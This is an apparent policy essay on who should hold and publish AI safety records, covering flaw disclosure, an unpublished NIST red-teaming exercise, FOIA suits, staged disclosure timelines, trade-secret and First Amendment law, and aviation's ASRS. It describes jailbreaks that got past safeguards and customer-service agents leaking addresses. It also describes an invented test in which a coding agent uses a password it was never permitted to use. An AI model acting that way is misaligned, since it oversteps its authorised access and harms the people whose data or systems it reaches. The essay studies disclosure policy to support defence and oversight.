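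#### Third-party flaw disclosure

Outsiders also find flaws before anything goes wrong. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, calls for a system of third-party flaw disclosure, in which people outside a company report flaws in its AI. It proposes standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send one report to every developer whose AI has the same flaw.

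A year later, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI* (2026). Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many researchers did not know that the developers' channels existed, and some people posted their jailbreaks on social media, which is the worst form of publication because attackers may see the method before the developer does.

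Many AI vendors have no channel for reporting security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 64% had one, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

Researchers want a different kind of protection from the safe harbour that companies want. A researcher who tests a model aggressively may violate its terms of use, and the developer could sue or close the researcher's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account closures, provided that they disclose responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive data. Developers could promise this in their own policies without waiting for legislation.

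### 139 findings and no report

In the autumn of 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online contest to make AI systems misbehave. NIST ran it with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, and any adult living in the United States could enter. The tasks were mild, such as getting an AI film guide to reveal spoilers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers then picked people from the 30 highest scorers for a more serious exercise that October at CAMLIS, a security conference.

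The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers tested Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, an avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence over two days in Arlington, Virginia. The companies had applied to take part, and some sent representatives. The researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards.

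Their second job was to judge whether NIST's own list of generative AI risks was useful for this kind of testing. Some of its categories were reportedly too vague.

The organisers completed a report, but the government never published it. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. One participant suspected the new administration disliked some of the social topics the tests covered. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so all these explanations rest on unnamed sources. None of them involves keeping the 139 ways past safeguards from attackers, which is the reason one would expect.

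Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise a year later, calling its results "scientifically significant" without listing them and crediting "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They had also worked on a similar exercise in Singapore, covering nine countries and languages. For that exercise, they name the government agency and say that the data helped to build new tests.

The four companies presumably learned what the researchers had done to their products. Other businesses that had built on Llama did not, and since anyone can download Llama, Meta could not fix their copies. In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for much the same kind of red-teaming, and whoever took up that work had to start without the earlier results. People using NIST's risk list also missed a warning that parts of it were hard to apply. That criticism contained nothing an attacker could use,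 but it might have embarrassed the agency. A custodian or a security agency that controls its own publications could also withhold embarrassing criticism, as CAISI's halt to public reports in 2026 suggests.

### The suit over the testing framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of executive power, is trying to obtain rules that affect who gets to see test results, rather than the results themselves.

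An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before anyone else. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework was supposed to include confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. On August 3 an official said it was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Only participating companies would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune (2026), called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

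Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the documents on August 7 and sued on September 1. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. A company left out of the programme cannot find out why. The complaint also brings up the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and the outside evaluators explained the failure within about six weeks, but they could not tell whether the government's framework tested for it.

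The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities
- the names of the "trusted partners" that get early access to models
- the legal authority for both programmes

On October 30 the White House cyber office replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's index of the withheld records. The framework is seven pages long. Another seven-page record is a draft executive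 order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 records are messages telling AI labs which partners could have early access. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

The government has a plausible case for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from companies' confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding the framework looks weaker. It cites the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified records. That claim should fail unless the official was wrong in August or the government has classified the framework since. It also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects warnings that companies share and less obviously covers rules the government wrote. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of this.

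More than two dozen groups have asked the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, lists Public Citizen and Free Press among them, along with the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. R Street's support is consistent with its analyst Adam Thierer's warning that broad incident reporting could burden developers, because publishing a developer's accidents could harm it far more than publishing the government's rules would. The coalition's breadth is therefore weak evidence that people agree about incident records.

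The suit also shows that records requests work poorly for this subject. Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that people filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year. At the Department of Education, a simple request took 171 days on average. Developers may release several models in that time. A law meant to give the public access to safety records would have to require their publication by a set date, whether or not anyone requests them.

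### Publishing in stages

Software companies have argued for decades about whether to keep flaws secret or publish them, and their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, and the company gets a fixed period to repair it. The finder then publishes, whether or not the repair is ready. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Since 2025, about a week after reporting a flaw, the team has also announced which company's product is affected, but not the technical details.

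Without the deadline, a company could keep a flaw private forever by never finishing the repair.

This scheme needs some changes to handle AI flaws. The same trick may work on several companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving a report do not pass it on by default. Their FLARE-AI system lets a researcher send one report to many recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres where developers could subscribe to reports about their own models, and a government agency for anything affecting cybersecurity. Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary software, because a developer can often make a failure rarer without being able to show that it has gone.

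Publishers can also leave out the details needed to reproduce a flaw. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public reports about AI agents, prints short excerpts as evidence but includes no new attack material.

#### A finding from January to January

In an invented case, a university researcher discovers on January 12, 2027 that a certain kind of message makes AI customer service agents reveal other customers' addresses. It works in 31 of 50 attempts on Company A's model and 12 of 50 on Company B's. It also works on an open model that anyone can download. The finding could come out like this:

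| Date | What happens | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2027 | The researcher sends the full finding to the three developers and a coordination centre | Nothing yet |
| January 19 | The centre posts a notice | The three models have a privacy flaw; a summary will follow by April 12 |
| March 2 | Company A releases a fix and the researcher repeats the test | The message now works in 1 of 50 attempts on Company A's model |
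| April 12 | The 90 days end, and Company B has no fix | The type of failure, model versions, test conditions and all the results, but not the wording |
| January 12, 2028 | The full record is due | The logs and the wording, unless a reviewer accepts a specific objection |

From January 19, a shop that uses Company B's agent could cut off the agent's access to the address list without knowing what the message was. The notice should be brief because it would also give attackers a hint.

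In this case, it seems better to require only the summary to be published at the April 12 deadline, though many software researchers would publish everything. The shop can act on a summary, but it can't retrain Company B's model, so publishing the wording would mostly help people who wanted the addresses. Company B would still have to explain to its customers why its competitor had managed a fix in seven weeks.

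The open model is the hardest case in January 2028, because its developer could object that the message still works on downloaded copies. The reviewer might reasonably withhold the message's wording for another year and release the rest. That reviewer should not work for the developers or for an agency that took part in the test. On this timetable, a summary of the 139 findings from October 2024 would have come out in late January 2025, and officials could not have blocked it for political reasons alone.

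### Would companies write less down?

An engineer who expects a report to appear in the newspaper will probably write it less candidly. This is a serious objection to publishing near-miss and root-cause reports, whose value depends mostly on what people are willing to admit. It matters much less for the 139 findings, or for any test that a government or a university runs itself, because these don't depend on the company's candour. The objection partly applies to logs. Publicity won't change what an agent's log contains, but it might lead a company to keep fewer logs or avoid searching them, so a duty to publish logs would need to be backed by a duty to preserve them.

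Supporters of public records can point out that OpenAI published its report on the breach without any special protection. But Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. The example is weak evidence of whether a company would report a near miss that nobody else had noticed.

Supporters of public records need evidence from other industries, because two claims they might make have not yet been tested in AI. The first is that people will keep reporting mistakes as long as the published version leaves out their names. The evidence for this comes mainly from aviation, and it may not apply to AI, which has so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the name. The second is that a legal duty to publish can replace goodwill, for which the obvious precedent is the law on publishing clinical trial results.

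### Would raw reports mislead?

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters an incident must pass to reach a public database: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it, and report it, the database has to pick it up, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. The biases at each step multiply. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. One makes a popular English-language chatbot, and 80% of its incidents pass each filter. The other sells software to foreign warehouses, and 50% pass. The database would then hold about 26 incidents for the first company (100 × 0.8⁶) and one or two for the second (100 × 0.5⁶), although both had the same number.

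*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors and warns that databases built on press coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but given this bias, the count doesn't establish that OpenAI's products are the second most dangerous.

Publishing companies' own records would remove some of these filters but make another worse, because a company that searches harder finds more incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and a competitor that searched none could publish a record with no incidents. The remedy is to publish the number of test runs and the number searched alongside the incidents. *Deviant Machines* also recommends publishing a count of the cases that safeguards contained. The argument for publishing these totals is arithmetic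 and doesn't depend on comparisons with other industries, but it assumes that journalists and customers will look at them as well as the incident count.

Biased reports can still reveal failures that existing tests miss, even if they are a poor basis for ranking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* analysed 336 records and found that much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and autonomy reflected how the cases had come to light, so it warns against treating the records as failure rates. But it also compared them with a standard set of tests in which attackers try to hijack an agent, and found failures that involved no attacker, which those tests could not have caught. The visa applications were a failure of that kind, and one public report of them would be enough for an engineer to add a broken form to the company's tests.

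## The case for company ownership, and the limits of trade secrecy

Under company ownership, an AI developer would keep its logs, test results and root-cause reports, choose what to share and with whom, and tell the government only about the serious events that a law lists. Good safety tests are expensive to build, and a developer that didn't want to give its tests to competitors wouldn't have to. The industry mainly argues that engineers will exchange more useful information in a small, trusted group than under a broad legal duty. Trade secret law also gives companies real but limited rights to keep commercial information to themselves.

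### The industry's case for narrow duties

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that proposals for AI records often mix up. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting starts with a defined event and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. Incident response means containing a failure and recovering from it. In the visa case, warning other developers about broken practice forms would be sharing, notifying a designated government office would be reporting, and cutting off the model's web access would be response.

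The Forum's advice would leave most of the records with companies, though it doesn't claim outright that companies should own them. It wants reporting to be compulsory only for events defined by specific thresholds or kinds of harm. Companies would mostly report near misses and other minor events voluntarily.

One argument for leaving records with companies is that a government office might receive too many minor reports to find the serious ones. Suppose the office can study 2,000 reports a year, and a broad law brings in 10,000, of which 50 describe something serious. If staff pick reports at random, they will find about 10 of the 50. Under a narrow law that brought in only 500 reports, including 40 of the serious ones, they could study every report and find all 40. But if companies gave each report a rough severity score, staff could study the 2,000 with the highest scores. If those included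 45 of the serious cases, staff would find more under the broad law than under the narrow one. This assumes honest scoring on an agreed scale, which doesn't exist yet, but the volume of reports is still a better reason to sort them than to not collect them.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a duty to report. A lawyer who thinks that warning competitors might start a reporting deadline will tell the engineers not to do it. The worry is reasonable, but California's 15-day deadline already runs from when the developer discovers an incident, whether or not it tells anyone else. Sharing does, however, create evidence of when the company knew. A legislature could address this by stating that a warning to other developers neither creates nor removes a duty to report, and that nobody may use the warning to prove the date of discovery.

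Two of the Forum's other points are easier to accept. A short deadline produces unreliable reports if the form requires a root cause before anyone has found it. The EU Code of Practice largely avoids this problem by calling for a first notice within days and a final report after the incident is over. The Forum also points out that an office able to receive reports may not be able to act on them. An office with no engineers could meet every statutory requirement and still be unable to help when an agent is loose in somebody's network.

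The Forum and GovAI disagree most clearly about near misses, which GovAI would require companies to report. The Forum is probably right that companies give better explanations through a voluntary channel, but it offers no solution for a company that shares nothing.

### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum can cite its own information-sharing channel as evidence. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement, open only to members, that took about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it.

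They can share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", which include hacking, acting autonomously, and helping with biological or nuclear weapons. The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests could plausibly count as a capability of concern.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses:

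- detecting threats
- safety-related model development
- planning for incidents
- evaluations
- safeguards
- safety research
- internal safety policies
- monitoring
- finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

If OpenAI shared a jailbreak with Meta, Meta could use it to test its own models and train them to resist it, but not to learn how to build a better product. These uses will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because resisting jailbreaks is part of what makes a product better.

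Outsiders can check very little of what happens next. The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the items members have shared. Members have also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance for questions that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. The May brief calls the first year's results "promising" and reports concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of items shared, the proportion from each company, or an example of a failure that a warning prevented, so readers can't tell whether the exchange is busy or two companies supply most of the material.

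The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, along with the typical time between a warning and a fix, without exposing anyone's secrets. The agreement is good evidence that competitors can write workable terms for sharing, but without those figures it is hard to judge how much they share.

The Forum's voluntary agreement also doesn't cover developers outside its membership. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, systematically shares incident data with others in the industry. The Forum intends to try sharing with nonmembers, but it can't make them join.

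### What a trade secret is

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it doesn't need an official grant, and its protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. In principle, almost any information can qualify. But Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that companies can more easily claim "nuts and bolts" details, such as a recipe, than a general description, because a description gives competitors less to copy.

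Trade secret law mainly forbids people to obtain, use or reveal a secret wrongfully. It doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently. It is also hard to prove that a competitor acted wrongfully. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* describes a suit that xAI brought after eight of its employees left for OpenAI. The judge ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

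US law also has an exception for whistleblowers. Since 2016, employees have been able to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade secret law, provided they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception leaves out many near misses because they violate no law.

#### One report, six claims

Imagine that a developer tests whether its coding agent will use a password it was never given permission to use. The testers leave the password in a file on a copy of an office network and run the agent 200 times. It uses the password in 14 of the runs, or 7%. The evaluation report has six parts, and the claims to secrecy differ a great deal:

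| Part of the report | What it contains | Trade secret claim | Other reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 14 of 200 runs | Weak | Few |
| Test method | The network, the tools, the model version and how testers counted a failure | Weak for an outline, stronger for an original test | Developers could train models to pass it |
| Prompts | The wording of each task, including one that nearly always causes the failure | Moderate | An attacker could use them |
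| Model details | Size, training data and reward settings | Strong | Thieves and foreign rivals would want them |
| Customer data | Messages from a bank that tried the agent | Mostly the bank's claim, if anyone's | Privacy law and the contract with the bank |
| Planned fix | A new filter in March, plus a new way of training | Weak for the fact of a fix, strong for the training method | Attackers learn how long the flaw will last |

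Customers most need the score and an outline of the method, which have the weakest claims to trade secrecy. If a company labels the whole report a trade secret because two of its six parts qualify, it also withholds the other four.

Several groups have tried to sort such information in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three tiers for sharing biological safety test results, based on weighing the benefits of openness against the danger of spreading harmful knowledge. Kolt and colleagues' *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sending details of training and architecture only to governments, and sending information about risks, incidents and safeguards to other developers and independent experts as well. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap. Under this framework, the new training method in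 the table should be shared with competitors because it is a safeguard, but also withheld from them because it is a way to build a more capable model.

### Reporting to a regulator

A trade secret that a company gives to a regulator remains a trade secret if the regulator keeps it confidential. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime. Drug and chemical companies have sent confidential formulas to government agencies for decades. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse to report to an agency, though it may justify asking how well the agency protects its files.

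In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold business information from the public. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had requested data on how much individual shops took in from the food stamp programme. FOIA exempts "confidential" business information, and lower courts had long required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information qualifies as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

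If a federal testing centre promised a developer confidentiality, the 7% score in the invented report could be exempt even though it would help no competitor. Agencies may still have to release some records under a 2016 rule that requires them to foresee a particular harm before withholding anything. The Court didn't apply that rule because the newspaper had filed its request before the rule existed, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether losing confidentiality is enough harm by itself. Congress could avoid this dispute by listing the parts of an evaluation record that an agency must release.

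Companies sometimes object to reporting on free speech grounds too. Oregon requires drug makers to explain certain large price increases to a state agency, giving figures for costs, sales and profits and a narrative account of what drove the decision. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that requirement in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). It treated the reports as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, although one judge dissented over the explanations of pricing strategy. The ruling is an encouraging precedent for root-cause reports, because requiring a developer to explain why its agent used a stolen password is roughly like requiring a drug company to explain a price increase.

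#### The European rules

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 leaves governments free to require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities or the public in the public interest. It also protects people who reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression, or to expose misconduct or illegal activity in the general public interest. A journalist who published a leaked account of a concealed break-in would have a reasonable defence, much stronger than that of someone who published the reward settings out of curiosity.

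Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the confidential business information and source code they receive, request only data they strictly need, and secure it properly. The duty of confidentiality has exceptions, including where the directive permits disclosure.

The same article requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. That rule suits a single inspection but makes it hard to keep a permanent collection. An investigator in 2030 might want to compare a new failure with one from 2026, but an official could have properly deleted the older file by then. A European archive of AI incidents would need to include long-term learning in its written purpose before it receives any reports.

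### Publishing

Publication ends a trade secret, so American companies argue that a law forcing them to publish takes their property. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation". Since the pesticide case of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), this requirement has covered trade secrets.

#### Monsanto's three periods

Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell them. A 1978 law let the agency release much of this data to the public and use it when judging competitors' products. Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court decided the case by asking what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study:

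1. Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised nothing about confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so disclosure would take nothing from it.
2. From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect it. Disclosing or using that data contrary to the promise could be a taking, and the government might have to pay.
3. After September 1978, the law told companies in advance what the agency could do with their studies. Monsanto could submit them on those terms or not sell the pesticide, so there was again no taking.

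The order of events mattered more than the public's need for the data. A legislature is in a strong position if it announces its disclosure rules before it receives the records, but it may have to pay compensation if it promises secrecy and later changes its mind.

The Court added in a footnote that a company can't claim a taking when its sales fall because the published data show that its product is harmful. The loss comes from customers valuing the product less, rather than from losing an advantage over competitors. The same reasoning applies to the 7% score. The developer might lose a great deal of business if the score were released, but mostly because buyers would know something true about the agent.

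#### Recipes and reasons

Massachusetts was less successful with its cigarette law, which required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston found a taking of the companies' property and upheld an order blocking the law, though the judges in the majority gave different reasons. The law let the state publish what amounted to a recipe under a fairly loose standard, and the lead opinion thought the companies got too little in return.

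In evaluation records, scores and accounts of harm resemble the pesticide studies, while training data and reward settings resemble the cigarette recipes. A law requiring companies to hand over the first group would probably be fairly safe legally, but extending it to the second would invite a serious challenge.

Oregon's drug law also lets the state publish a claimed trade secret when the public interest requires it. The drug makers argued that every possible use of this clause would be a taking, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade association, asked the Supreme Court to review the case, objecting that under the court's reasoning a manufacturer could never bring a takings claim. That may overstate the result, because Oregon had never used the clause, and a company whose formula the state published would have a more concrete complaint.

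#### California's redactions

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

Developers don't need anyone's approval for a redaction before publication. A developer could write "details of internal testing removed to protect trade secrets", and readers could not tell whether the missing paragraph described a training method or an embarrassing test score. California's attorney general could presumably ask for the original. A stronger rule would require a reviewer to compare a sample of redacted documents with the originals each year and publish how often the company had removed too much.

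The redaction rule may also limit what California can do later. Developers now write and store these documents under a law that lets them withhold their trade secrets. If the state published the originals in 2029, it would be doing roughly what the Court warned against in the second of Monsanto's periods. Hattingh observes that legislators have an opportunity now, while industry expectations are still forming. That opportunity shrinks with each year that companies keep these secrets under the current rules.

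### xAI and the right not to speak

A company that loses its takings claim can still argue that the government is forcing it to speak. The main test of that argument in AI is a suit over training data rather than safety records. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their generative models. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources of the data, its quantity and whether it includes personal information.

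xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. A day later it published a short summary that it says reveals no secrets.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter competitively, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that wants to keep a safety record secret should likewise expect to have to identify the particular secret, at least to the judge.

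xAI did better on speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts choose among three tests:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and it usually loses.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than it needs to.
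- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are not unduly burdensome, and most laws survive it.

Bernal applied the middle test and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim once both sides had produced more evidence. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's argument that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California replies that xAI hasn't named a single secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer what limits the state's power to demand information. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for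 xAI while the case proceeds, though the judges' reasoning could apply much more widely.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Opponents of the suit think this outcome is unlikely but serious enough to fight. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one of their briefs, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. Hattingh expects the safety laws to be more secure than AB 2013 because they concern mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and already exempt trade secrets. That reasoning is persuasive against a takings claim but less reassuring against a free speech claim, which the trade secret exemption does little to answer.

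Earlier Ninth Circuit cases suggest that safety records containing a company's opinions on contested subjects would be the hardest to make companies publish. The court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children. Both laws required companies to give such opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments.

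A test result such as "The agent used the password in 14 of 200 runs" is a fact about a product, but the safety frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 makes developers publish contain many judgments, such as "This model poses an acceptable risk to society." If the courts become stricter, a law that requires publication of test results could survive even if one that requires publication of risk assessments is struck down. Regulators could probably still collect the assessments in confidence, given what happened in Oregon.

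### Sharing with competitors

A company that shares a secret under a confidentiality agreement keeps its legal rights against everyone else but loses its advantage over the companies it told. Trade secret law doesn't prevent a company from sharing voluntarily, but antitrust law might.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can help them make such agreements. Suppose two developers find that the same message makes both their coding agents leak passwords. They can share the message and their test results with little antitrust risk. If they also tell each other that they will postpone their next models until March, each learns that it can wait without losing customers to the other. If they agree to wait, they have limited competition between themselves, perhaps for an excellent reason, and a court might have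 to decide whether that reason justifies the agreement.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry about cybersecurity. They said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, because such information is usually technical and quite different from prices, output or business plans. A jailbreak fits that description well, but the "planned fix" in the invented report fits only in part, since a release date is a business plan. A custodian between the companies could remove such details before passing a warning on.

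The Frontier Model Forum says its exchange ensures antitrust compliance but doesn't explain how. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement. The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would also cover some of their technical warnings.

An exchange can also harm competition by leaving companies out. If six large developers had warnings that a smaller one couldn't get, customers might reasonably prefer the six. Admitting any developer that contributes its own information and can protect what others share would reduce that problem.

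A law that forced companies to give secrets to their rivals would be harder to defend than the Forum's voluntary arrangement, but pesticide law offers a way to do it. Under the 1978 rules, a company had ten years of exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient. For 15 years after a company submitted other data, a competitor could rely on them if it offered to pay, and an arbitrator set the price if the two couldn't agree. A law could likewise require a developer that had spent heavily on a set of safety tests to license them to other developers for a fee, which would preserve much of the incentive to build good tests. A fee would make little sense for information about a near miss, because the company didn't spend money to develop it and other developers need to hear about it quickly.

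### Making secrecy cheaper to respect

Some of the risk of disclosure comes from how people get access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks of letting outside testers see more of a model. An evaluator who receives the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to infer something about its size and design. An evaluator who tests several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

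Other industries manage similar risks with routine measures such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read a document but not take it away. Charnock and colleagues think these would probably handle most of the danger, though they take staff time that a developer may not have. An investigator could use the same room to read the transcripts of a break-in. PCII's limits on release and use could protect the notes if the subject qualified.

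The other problem is that a company loses almost nothing by claiming secrecy. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, or more than four per report. By the end of 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to the industry's account in the Ninth Circuit case. The state had the power to publish claimed secrets in the public interest but had never done so. Some of those claims were surely sound, but a company has little reason to be selective when no one overrules its claims.

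An AI law could make companies more selective about claiming secrecy by setting a standard format for the record. The score, the model version and an outline of the test would go in a part that the company could not mark as secret. Prompts and model details would go in a separate annex, where the company would have to state what a competitor would gain from each item. A reviewer would check a sample, and the company would pay a fee for baseless claims. For records written after the law took effect, the *Monsanto* decision gives the state a good defense against most takings claims, but not against a free speech claim, so the public part should contain only facts.

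Better forms won't help when the trade secret is what explains the incident. Suppose the new training method that makes a developer's models better than anyone else's also led an agent to learn to use stolen passwords. A regulator could read about the method in confidence and order changes. Other developers could get a warning about the kind of reward that causes the behaviour, without the settings. If they needed the settings, the government could still publish them, but it should expect to have to compensate the developer.

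## What confidential reporting achieved in aviation

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but airlines had no system for sharing such warnings, so TWA's pilots never heard about it.

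The crash helped persuade the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Several proposals for AI incident reporting are modeled on it. Supporters of confidentiality claim that it brings in reports people wouldn't otherwise file, and that those reports make flying safer. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### How a report becomes anonymous

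Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends to 3,000 feet instead of 4,000, and nothing else happens. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) contains the rules that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, has agreed to follow, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle each report. The process works roughly like this:

1. The pilot sends NASA a written account. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else can file too.
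2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the reporter's name stays on it.
3. If the report reveals a hazard that someone could fix, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever is responsible. It can't order them to do anything.
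4. An analyst may phone the pilot to ask questions.
5. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Later it destroys the original report.
6. Selected reports go into a database that anyone can search. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them.

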